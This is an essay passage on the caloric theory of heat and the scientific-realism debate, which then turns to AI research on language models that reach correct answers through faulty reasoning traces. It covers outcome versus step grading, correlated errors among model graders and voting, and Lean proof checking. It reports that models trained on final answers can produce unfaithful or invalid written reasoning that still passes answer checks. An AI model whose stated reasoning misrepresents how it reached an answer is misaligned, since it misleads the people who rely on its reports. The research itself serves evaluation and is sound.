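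In 2013, Moti Mizrahi tried a fairer count, using a random sample of 40 theories. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of them, still debated 12 per cent and accepted the rest. This does not settle much either, because Laudan asked whether acceptance is a sign of truth.

Laudan's list is stronger as a set of counterexamples. If a theory can make striking predictions while its central claims are false, truth is not needed to explain its success. One good example would weaken the inference from success to truth, to a degree that depends on how impressive the success was and how much the false claims contributed to it. By this standard, the four humours are a poor example and caloric is a better one. Caloric appears again on the longer lists that Lyons and Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, drew up to replace Laudan's.

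### Psillos's defence

Psillos defended realism against Laudan in a 1994 paper and a 1999 book. He agreed that caloric does not exist, but argued that the theory's successes did not come from the belief that heat is a substance. His position is a form of *selective realism*, the view that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced the success. Philip Kitcher independently reached a similar view, distinguishing the posits used in a theory's successful explanations from those the theory merely presupposes.

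According to Psillos, the laws of calorimetry, the law of adiabatic change and Carnot's theory of engines were independent of the idea that heat is a material fluid. He also maintained that the leading calorists were themselves cautious about the fluid. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* cites his verdict that Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound "did not depend on this hypothesis".

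Psillos is right that these results do not depend on heat being a fluid. Black's rule for mixing, Laplace's formula and Carnot's proof would all hold as they are if heat were a motion whose total amount never changed.

But besides the fluid, the theory also wrongly assumed that heat is conserved. Carnot's proof depends on this assumption, and people who thought heat was a motion usually shared it. A physicist could therefore have been as cautious about the fluid as Psillos describes and still have made Carnot's mistake. Carnot himself, who doubted the theory's foundations, was roughly in this position.

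Realism is easier to defend against the charge that caloric's successes depended on heat being a *substance* than against the charge that they depended on heat being *conserved*. Laplace's formula does not depend on conservation at all, but Carnot's own proof does.

### Discovery, derivation and justification

In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2002) reached the opposite conclusion from Psillos. He argued that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that caloric therefore remains a good example for Laudan.

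LSE's *Chang's Challenge from Caloric*, a set of questions for students, lists the properties in question: temperature was the density of caloric, its particles repelled one another, and compressing a gas turned latent caloric into sensible caloric. Laplace inferred from the last of these that air heats up in a sound wave.

Chang and Psillos can both be right, because caloric could be "central" to a result in several ways. A physicist might have needed caloric to think of the result, to derive it, or to have a good reason for believing it at the time.

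| | To think of it | To derive it | To justify it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound | Helpful, probably not necessary | No | Partly |
| Carnot's theorem | Very helpful | Only in Carnot's own proof | Yes, until 1850 |
| Freezing point under pressure | Helpful, by way of Carnot's theorem | Only as an approximation | Partly, by way of Carnot's theorem |

Chang's account fits the way Laplace presented his idea in 1816. But Laplace might not have needed latent caloric. Biot treated the warming of compressed air as an established fact, and someone who started from that fact could have found the formula without any opinion about what heat is.

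The caloric theory was more useful to Carnot. His belief that heat is conserved probably helped him see that an engine needs a cold body, and his only proof of his theorem depended on that belief. From 1824 until Clausius and Thomson based new proofs on the second law, anyone who rejected the conservation of heat had no proof of the theorem, though they could still cite the experimental evidence that had begun to support it.

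The no-miracles argument concerns how predictions are derived, because it is meant to explain why they come true. How someone came to think of a prediction does not explain that. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but the success of benzene chemistry is not evidence for anything in the daydream. Psillos therefore has the stronger argument about Laplace. Chang's history is relevant to a different question, whether a doubtful hypothesis can be worth pursuing, as caloric was.

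Lyons would not accept this division. He thinks realists should credit the assumptions a scientist actually used to make a prediction, whether or not other assumptions could have replaced them. By that standard, latent caloric deserves some of the credit for Laplace's formula, which is a problem for realists. But if removing an assumption from a derivation leaves the formula exactly the same, that assumption can hardly explain the formula's success.

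Chang also argued, independently of the history, that the survival of part of an old theory in a new one does not prove that part true. Errors can survive too. In 1851 physicists who had given up caloric were still using Delaroche and Bérard's faulty ratio of the specific heats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos replies that survival is only the first step. He argues that the surviving claims form a growing network that keeps producing successful predictions, and that the best explanation for this is that they are largely true. Votsis and Schurz also accept that successive theories could converge on something false, so they do not rest realism on historical survival alone.

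Elsamahi criticised Psillos, Kitcher and the structural realist John Worrall together in *A Critique of Localized Realism* (2005), and re-examined Psillos's history of caloric. "Localized realism" is a fair name for the strategy the three share, which lets a realist accept the successful parts of a theory without believing in caloric or the ether, but is useful only if someone can identify those parts.

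### Choosing the parts to believe

Philosophers today know which parts of the caloric theory were false, so they can easily avoid giving those parts any credit. Kyle Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, objected that selective realism is unconvincing unless realists can say in advance which parts of a theory are idle. Otherwise they are using modern physics to decide both what the old theory got right and what made it successful. In a 2006 book, he wrote that the two judgements have "a common source in our present beliefs about nature", so their agreement is no surprise.

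Psillos replied that one can often find the source of a theory's success without knowing what will replace it. His example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun slowly shifts. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds of this shift per century, and astronomers knew that it did so through the gravitational pull of the other planets. Einstein accepted that part of the explanation and set out to explain the rest of the shift.

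The caloric theory supplies examples for both sides. Physicists in 1816 could have shown that Laplace's formula does not need caloric, using only the gas law, the definitions of the two specific heats and some calculus. Stanford's objection therefore fails here in principle. In practice, the earliest clear statement of the point that Truesdell found dates from 1868, after physicists had given up caloric.

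Carnot's theorem supports Stanford's argument better. Nobody could see that the theorem would survive without the conservation of heat until they had a replacement for that premise, and the second law was not yet available. *Small-r realism* (2026) uses Carnot's book to illustrate how hard it can be to identify the indispensable parts of a theory, even in retrospect. The chapter recommends judging the evidence for each scientific claim separately instead of searching for a general rule.

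#### The calorists' own opinions

Psillos's further answer to the charge of hindsight was that scientists themselves can tell which parts of their theories the evidence supports, so a realist can follow their judgement. His evidence was that Black thought the fluid theory more probable than its rival but saw serious difficulties in it, and that Lavoisier and Laplace were neutral in their memoir of 1783. They wrote of the two theories of heat, "We will not decide at all between the two foregoing hypotheses", and added that both might be true at once. They based their experiments on a principle that both theories shared, that simple mixing conserves free heat.

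Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, examines how Psillos and Stanford each read these texts. Stanford read the same statements in their historical context. Black distrusted theories in general, as many Scottish followers of Newton did, so his reserve about caloric does not show that he thought the evidence for it especially weak. He also rejected the motion theory because it could not account for latent heat. Lavoisier and Laplace were introducing a new instrument, the ice calorimeter, and had good reason to assure readers that it would work whichever theory of heat they accepted. Later in the same memoir they explained particular phenomena by treating heat as a substance, and Lavoisier went on to use caloric throughout his chemistry.

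Some philosophers doubt that history can settle such a dispute. Kinzel argues in *Narrative and Evidence* that anyone who writes a historical case study has to select and interpret the facts in light of theoretical commitments. Case studies can therefore give a philosophical view some support, but they cannot decide between rival views. Cañas replies that historians share standards that do not depend on anyone's view of realism. They expect an account to consider all the relevant texts and to read each one in its historical context. Stanford's account meets these standards better than Psillos's, so the evidence favours Stanford.

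This is a sensible way to judge the two accounts, and the verdict seems right on the whole. It is a little less clear for Lavoisier than for Black, since Lavoisier granted even in his *Elements of Chemistry* that the fluid might be hypothetical.

The dispute also focuses on the wrong people, since Black died in 1799 and Lavoisier in 1794, before any of the theory's most impressive results. A realist guided by scientists' own judgements should look to those of Laplace in 1816, Carnot in 1824 and the Thomsons in 1849. Laplace thought the speed of sound had proved his account of latent heat beyond argument. Carnot and William Thomson had doubts about the theory, but they and James Thomson still based their results on the conservation of heat. Each of these scientists was cautious about something, but none of their judgements would have led a realist to reject the premise that was false.

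#### A rule for leaving out what is unnecessary

Some realists have looked for a rule that identifies the working and idle parts of a theory before a better theory is available. Vickers proposed a recipe for identifying at least some of these parts, and in 2017 he gave a precise condition, which Mario Alai has defended. Under this condition, an assumption deserves no credit if it contributes to a derivation only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough by itself.

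*Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* explains the idea with swans. Someone who believes that all swans are white can predict that the next swan in Urbino will be white. But they could make the same prediction if they believed only that all European swans are white, or only that all swans in Urbino are. The correct prediction therefore gives no reason to believe anything about swans in Australia, many of which are black.

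The rule works well on Laplace's derivation of his formula for the speed of sound. His account of latent caloric implies that sudden compression warms air by a certain amount. This weaker claim is true and is enough to derive the formula. A realist who applied the rule in 1816 would have believed in the warming and withheld judgment about caloric.

Carnot's proof is a harder case for the realist. It needs only part of the conservation of heat, the weaker claim that engines never destroy heat. A realist following the rule in 1824 would therefore have dropped the claim that heat cannot be created but kept the false belief that engines never destroy it.

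The proof works if we assume only that heat carries with it some quantity that no engine can destroy, in an amount fixed by the heat and the temperature. This still weaker claim is true, because entropy is such a quantity. The caloric theory implies it, because caloric would be one too. The rule can therefore give the right answer for Carnot, but only to someone who has thought of looking for a quantity other than heat, and in 1824 there was no reason to look for one.

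The rule also has no obvious stopping point. One can weaken Carnot's premises until only the theorem is left, or weaken the theorem until only the one tested prediction is left. Dean Peters objects that the rule leaves out how theories unify different facts. James Thomson's calculation for ice illustrates the problem. He strictly needed only the premise that Carnot's function has the same value for ice at 0 °C as for steam at 0 °C. But he believed this because of a theorem about every substance, and without the theorem it would have been a guess.

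### Whether the structure survived

Vickers noticed that his rule might leave a realist with nothing but mathematics. Some philosophers, called *structural realists*, accept that. They think science can discover how unobservable things are related to one another and to what we observe, but not what they are in themselves. Henri Poincaré held a view of this kind in 1900, when French intellectuals were complaining that scientific theories never last. He answered that the ruins of old theories "can still be good for something", because the equations often remain true after scientists have changed their minds about what the symbols stand for. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as a reply to Laudan.

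Votsis and Schurz tested structural realism against the caloric theory. They listed five of the theory's successes and had space to examine two, the expansion of bodies on heating and the absorption of latent heat. For expansion, they found the same chain of relations in the caloric theory and the theory that replaced it, with only the source of the outward push changed. They concluded that this structure produced the success and survived the change of theory, as structural realists would expect.

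They found less in common between the two accounts of latent heat. Both theories include the observation that melting ice stays at the same temperature, but a philosopher who believes only in what we can observe would keep that too. The only other claim to survive was that some unobserved cause accounts for it, which leaves very little for a realist to be right about. This is also close to a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 and that still troubles structural realism. If a theory claims only that *some* things are related in a certain pattern, it can hardly be false as long as it fits the observations and the world contains enough things.

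The more mathematical results make a better test, and several support Votsis and Schurz. The equation for adiabatic changes is the same in both theories. Clapeyron's equation keeps its form, with J/T in place of Carnot's function. The rule that an ideal engine gives out as much heat as it takes in is false, but it comes closer to the truth as the temperature difference shrinks. Votsis and Schurz allow for such cases, since they require structure to survive only "in some limit form".

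Laplace's law for the specific heat of air is harder to accommodate. He derived it from the caloric theory, using a value of γ from a separate experiment, and it agreed closely with Delaroche and Bérard's measurements on compressed air. Yet no part of the law survived, even as an approximation.

A structural realist can reply that this was never a real success because the measurement was wrong, but nobody had shown the error before the 1850s. A physicist in 1825 who believed only in the structure of successful theories would have had as much reason to trust the law of specific heat as the law of adiabatic change. So hindsight enters the argument earlier than Stanford suggested, because philosophers use it to decide which results count as successes as well as which parts of a theory produced them.

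### Which successes were novel predictions

Realists have also answered Laudan by raising the standard of success. A theory built to fit a fact will fit it whether or not the theory is true, so the fit needs no miracle to explain it. Tulodziecki recounts that Psillos wanted success to include *use-novel* predictions, which are predictions of facts that the theorist did not use in constructing the theory, even if people already knew them. A prediction of a fact that nobody yet knows is novel in a stronger sense, since the theorist could not have used that fact.

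None of the five successes on Votsis and Schurz's list clearly meets either standard. People already knew that bodies expand when heated, that gases are springy and that hot things cool down, and caloric theorists designed the fluid to explain these facts. Black found latent heat and specific heat by experiment, and the idea of latent caloric came afterwards. If only novel predictions need a realist explanation, the two cases Votsis and Schurz examined do not need one.

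The speed of sound is a borderline case, and the LSE questions for students include whether it is novel in Psillos's sense. The French Academy had measured it 78 years before Laplace's note, so it was already known. Whether it was use-novel depends on the hypothesis. It was use-novel for the caloric theory in general, because Black and Lavoisier had not considered sound when they developed the idea of latent caloric. But Biot and Laplace proposed that sound waves heat the air to explain why Newton's calculated speed was too low, so the existence of a gap between his speed and the measured one was not novel for that hypothesis.

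Laplace's formula contains no number he could adjust to fit the size of the gap, once someone has measured γ without using sound, as Gay-Lussac and Welter did with their flask. The speed calculated from their value was therefore a use-novel success, though slightly inaccurate. Laplace's 1816 announcement was not a success of the same quality, because it relied on two errors that cancelled.

Carnot's theory did better, because he deduced a new result from it about the specific heats of different gases, which Dulong's experiments later very nearly confirmed.

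James Thomson's prediction that pressure lowers the freezing point of water is the best candidate for what the no-miracles argument requires, a precise and surprising prediction that the theorist could not have arranged to get right. It comes much closer than the speed of sound does. Nobody had observed the effect, and Thomson had no number to adjust, since the value of Carnot's function came from measurements on steam. William Thomson's experiment then confirmed the direction of the effect beyond doubt and its size roughly.

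Philosophers seem to have made little use of the freezing point prediction. It is not among Votsis and Schurz's five successes, and *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* and the LSE questions both use the speed of sound as their example of a prediction from the caloric theory. This is unfortunate, because the freezing point is a harder test for both sides. It would give Laudan's followers a prediction that was novel by any definition, made by authors who named the false premise they were using. Realists could answer that the premise was off by only one part in 36,000 in this calculation, and that the result really depended on Carnot's theorem, which is true.

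Anyone who applied the no-miracles argument to the whole caloric theory in January 1850 would have concluded that heat is conserved, as William's own report encouraged readers to do. Yet within the year Clausius and William were both combining Carnot's theorem with Joule's principle. Both chose correctly without knowing modern thermodynamics, which they were still inventing. They knew which part of the old theory to give up from Joule's experiments, not from studying the theory's successes.

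## Correct answers from faulty reasoning in AI systems

Joule's experiments gave physicists a direct test of the caloric theory's false premise. People who use AI systems often have no such test of whether the argument for a correct answer is sound. Many *language models*, which are programs that generate text, write out a series of steps called a *reasoning trace* before giving an answer. A computer can instantly compare the answer with an answer key, but checking the steps usually takes an expert or another fallible model.

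*Outcome grading* means scoring a solution only on its final answer, while *step grading* means checking whether each step is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer through a false step passes outcome grading but fails step grading.

### Training on final answers

In a common form of training, a model attempts each problem many times and is trained to make the successful attempts more likely. A program usually judges success by the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives two prominent examples. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers in the required format and did not directly assess the content of the reasoning traces. The developers of Kimi K1.5 also judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer. Such training encourages any text that helps the model reach the right answer, even text that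 contains mistakes.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution by a model that learned from final answers. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. It multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the correct answer, 12.

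The answer is right because 2 is the right number to multiply by, although the reason given for using 2 is absurd. Replacing the false statement with "the question is about 2 days" does not change the answer, so checking the answer against a key cannot reveal the mistake.

Outcome grading remains popular because it takes little work and performs well when only the answer matters. Uesato and colleagues estimate that writing a final answer takes one to four *tokens*, or short pieces of text, while a worked solution takes hundreds.

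### Early measurements

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of grading on problems in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained one version of the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They gave another version only a few worked solutions as examples, then repeatedly had it generate its own and trained it on those that reached the right answer.

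Each version generated 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers then chose an answer either by taking the most common one or by using a *reward model*, a second model trained to score solutions. People looked for mistakes in 200 solutions from each system that had reached the correct answer.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
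| Worked solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Systems that learned from final answers gave almost as many right answers as those that learned from worked solutions, but more of their right answers contained faulty steps. The human graders often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The figure of 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if both graders had to object to a step and 31.7 per cent if one objection were enough, so the differences between systems are less certain than the decimal places make them look.

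Unexpectedly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgements of individual steps more often (85 per cent of the time) than with its own training labels (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

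Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, graded steps on a much larger scale. At OpenAI, they used models based on GPT-4 and the harder problems from a collection called MATH. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution of 30 steps, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, would score 0.74.

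Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, this reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large step-trained reward model in place of human graders. Training on that model's rating of each whole solution worked better than training on the answer key, because checking only the final answer counted solutions that were right by luck as correct. Training on its ratings of each step worked better still, since these also showed where each mistake was.

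All these scores measure the share of final answers that were correct. The experiments therefore show that grading each step helps to find correct answers, but not how often the chosen solutions had sound reasoning at every step.

### Faulty steps in recent models

Later models make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but their correct answers can still rest on bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions that a weaker model had sometimes answered correctly, but only through faulty reasoning. Among correct answers, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 for GPT-5 (the strongest of the four), 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the questions were selected for this error, the rates are a poor guide to how common it is in general.

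*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) estimated the rate of illegitimate shortcuts in AI solutions at about 37 per cent in mathematics, 22 per cent in physics and 38 per cent in chemistry. The estimates came from an AI auditor's figures for a large collection of solutions, corrected using the judgements of experts with doctorates. The experts examined 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without seeing the auditor's verdicts on them. These shortcut rates are not directly comparable with the rates of faulty steps in school arithmetic, because a shortcut need not contain a false statement.

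Puduppully and colleagues avoided relying on human judgement by using artificial problems that a program can check completely. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 sections of small intestine. The question is how many organs each marsh has. The program checks the arithmetic of every step and whether the step uses the right quantities.

In a reasoning trace, a model could calculate the number of organs in each manatee by adding 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of glands. Both numbers are 21, so the total would be correct even though the step makes no sense. Laplace made a similar mistake when he explained the speed of sound, because he used the right amount of heat but was wrong about where it came from.

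The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On problems of 23 operations, the model got 58 per cent of the answers right, and 31.6 per cent of its correct answers on the hardest problems had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of arithmetic or form, only wrong choices of quantity. Frontier models are much larger and might behave differently, but this experiment shows that a model can produce faulty traces even when trained only on valid ones.

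### Training on corrupted reasoning

If the written steps produce the answer, training a model on wrong steps should ruin its answers. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by pairing each problem and its correct answer with the written steps, or trace, from a different problem. In a milder version, they shuffled a tenth of the text in the trace's sentences. No model trained in either way ever wrote a valid trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

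| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The models trained on other problems' traces answered nearly every question of up to four operations, so they must have solved short problems without using what they wrote. On long problems, they did barely better than a program that always answers zero, which scores about 15 per cent. Lightly shuffling the traces barely reduced accuracy at any length, perhaps because a shuffled trace still contains most of the original information.

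In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) reports a similar experiment on a different kind of task. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar problems. The salt-marsh experiment had the opposite result on unfamiliar problems, so the effect of bad traces evidently depends on the task and on how researchers corrupt the traces.

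*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on correct answers with incorrect traces still answered well. On one set of questions, 32.7 per cent of the models' responses had a right answer and a wrong trace, and only 2.5 per cent had both right.

These experiments show a difference between AI systems and the caloric theorists. Anyone can check that Carnot's proof fails without the conservation of heat. Removing a false sentence from a model's trace shows whether the written argument depends on it, but the model may have found its answer another way. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a model's reasoning may take place in its internal activity, which the trace need not describe. A model can therefore calculate correctly and make a mistake only when writing up the steps, or guess the answer and still write a flawless trace. Puduppully and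 colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning.

Someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true has less need to know what produced the argument for it, because a valid argument from true premises is a good reason to believe its conclusion regardless. Readers of Carnot's book could judge the proof without knowing how he had thought of his theorem. But the replacement test that worked on caloric cannot by itself explain why a model succeeds.

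### A current test of final answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used outcome grading to test AI systems on theoretical physics research. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems, most of which extend a known calculation to a new case. An expert in the right field could typically solve one in a day or less. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with web access and programming tools, answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without web access, it answered 46 correctly.

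The researchers chose answers that are very hard to guess. Where a problem called for a formula, they told the system which values to use and graded the resulting number. A lucky guess at a long decimal is unlikely, and so is a pair of errors that cancel, as they did in Laplace's calculation of γ. Many false premises would also have changed the number. In a problem about a black hole in four dimensions, two weaker models used formulas that hold only in five dimensions and got the wrong answer. One of those models also made a sign error that spread through a set of linked problems.

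The score is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can carry out difficult calculations correctly, and it would be unreasonable to attribute 49 successes to luck. Each system attempted the full set only once, so a difference of a few problems between systems means little.

A correct number can still come from a wrong reason for a correct formula, or from an approximation that is false in general but accurate in the case at hand. If an examiner in 1849 had asked how far one atmosphere of pressure lowers the freezing point of water, James Thomson's answer of 0.0075 °C would have earned full marks. If the question had been how much work an engine can do between 100 °C and 0 °C, the same theory would have given a wrong answer. Outcome grading exposes a false premise only if the premise leads to a wrong answer on at least one question.

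*PHYRD* (2026), another set of research problems in physics, scores derivations as well as final answers. The paper argues that numerical agreement does not show that an analytical argument is valid. The set includes 63 problems based on published derivations and 43 that change the theoretical conditions, which makes it harder to succeed with a formula that works only in the original setting. Some of the failures were missing arguments, which a test of final answers could easily have overlooked.

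Answer keys can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as incorrect, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the system's answer matched the corrected one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 reference answers to physics questions from a widely used test, Humanity's Last Exam, were incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had physicists sort apparent failures on several tests into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader and faulty questions. It concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the leading models had nearly reached the top of the scale. Scores based on final answers can therefore understate a model's ability as well as hide flaws in its reasoning.

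Chandra and colleagues also say that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has found a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, current systems are poor at judging which problems are interesting, and at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. Carnot's achievement was largely in choosing and formulating a problem, which a set of problems with known answers would not have tested.

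### Step grading by people and models

The obvious remedy is to grade the reasoning steps. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree, as the school arithmetic showed, so many researchers use a model instead.

Models are useful graders but still miss serious errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested them on 21 difficult proofs. When the model read each proof as a whole, the standard check, it caught 8 of the 10 that were explicitly invalid. The two it missed contained false mathematics that looked rigorous, on topics where its knowledge was weak. The researchers built a system to catch such errors by examining one step at a time, but it failed to verify three of the valid proofs. The sample is too small to give precise rates for either method.

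*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise found that frontier models miss critical errors when they check advanced proofs. Skill at writing proofs did not reliably go with skill at checking them, so the best model at solving a problem may not be the best at grading the solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the AI auditor estimated the rate of shortcuts at about 31 per cent in mathematics, 13 per cent in physics and 21 per cent in chemistry. Correcting these figures with the experts' judgements raised all three and nearly doubled the one for chemistry.

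Checking each step also catches only departures from what the grader believes, so even a good grader will miss a false premise they share. In 1824, a careful grader who went through Carnot's proof line by line would probably have marked the conservation of heat as correct.

### Agreement between answers

Another common remedy is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *self-consistency*, one model attempts a problem repeatedly, and the most common answer is chosen. One can also poll different models. The method works if wrong answers differ from one another while right ones agree, so it works badly if the errors have a common cause.

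*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, random wrong choices would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and one closely related pair did so 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the correlation may persist as models improve.

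*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. These shared errors weakened majority voting. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

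The same thing can happen within a single model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting among a small model's own attempts made it less accurate on most problems in a hard science test. The attempts clustered on a wrong answer, which the vote then selected.

Longer reasoning does not make the errors more varied either. Qwen3 can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the two modes while keeping everything else the same. He collected eight attempts at each problem from two sizes of the model and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem would match. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised that chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. The chance rose for both sizes on all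 five problem sets he tried.

Reasoning also made the models right more often. Problems that they solved in fewer than half of their attempts became 2.7 times rarer. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics set, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off. Voting still helps on average, but the errors left afterward are often ones the model makes consistently.

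A short calculation shows how much correlation matters when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same claims. Suppose they wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and a fraction p₂ of the false ones, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both accept a false claim with probability

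p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the models' error rates are 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both models accept 0.5 per cent of the false claims. This rises to 2.1 per cent with a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' outputs. If the other model shares every error of the better one, it rises to 5 per cent, and the other model catches none of the better model's errors.

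One study tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. For the worst pairs of models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors but made little difference to the number of false claims that both accepted. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation and varied widely from pair to pair.

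Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, its answers are contradictory, so at least one must be wrong. Two models that both do this share an error. But a model that labels only the false statement as true is consistent, so if two models both make that mistake, checking for contradictions can't distinguish them from two models that are both right.

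A poll of physicists in 1824 would have failed in the same way, because most supporters of either theory of heat believed that the total amount of heat never changed. Joule's measurements were more persuasive because his methods had so little in common that no single mistake was likely to affect them all. Two language models trained on much the same text are a weaker check on each other than Joule's methods were.

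### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of a step. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to test every inference.

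In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that about 100 mathematicians had proved in some 15,000 pages. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

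The work exposed many errors in the published proof, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. The new proof also had to depart notably from the old one in 34 places. The most substantial departure concerned a component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

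Like the mathematical result, Carnot's theorem is true, but it was first proved from a false premise and only later given a sound proof. In the mathematical case, the false assertion went uncorrected for about forty years in one of the most celebrated proofs of the twentieth century. Lean rejects such a step no matter how many experts believe it.

The guarantee covers only the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may not be the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's standard natural numbers include zero, so the obvious translation is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

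A more common mistake is to prove a true statement that is not the one of interest. Xena counts about 290 papers with accompanying Lean code in a large release of mathematics by OpenAI. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

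Even reading a statement can be hard. The classification theorem, for example, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a mistaken one would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

Proof checkers such as Lean do not test whether a physical theory's axioms are true of the world. Someone could write Carnot's proof in Lean with two axioms: an engine gives out all the heat it takes in, and no machine can produce work from nothing. Lean would accept the proof, but this would establish only that the theorem follows from the axioms. Only an experiment such as Joule's could show that the axiom about heat is false.

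Writing the proof in Lean would still have been worthwhile, because Lean requires every assumption to be stated. A formal version of Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, for example, would have had to state that the air stays at a constant temperature, so physicists would at least have known that this was one of the premises to question.

### When faulty steps matter

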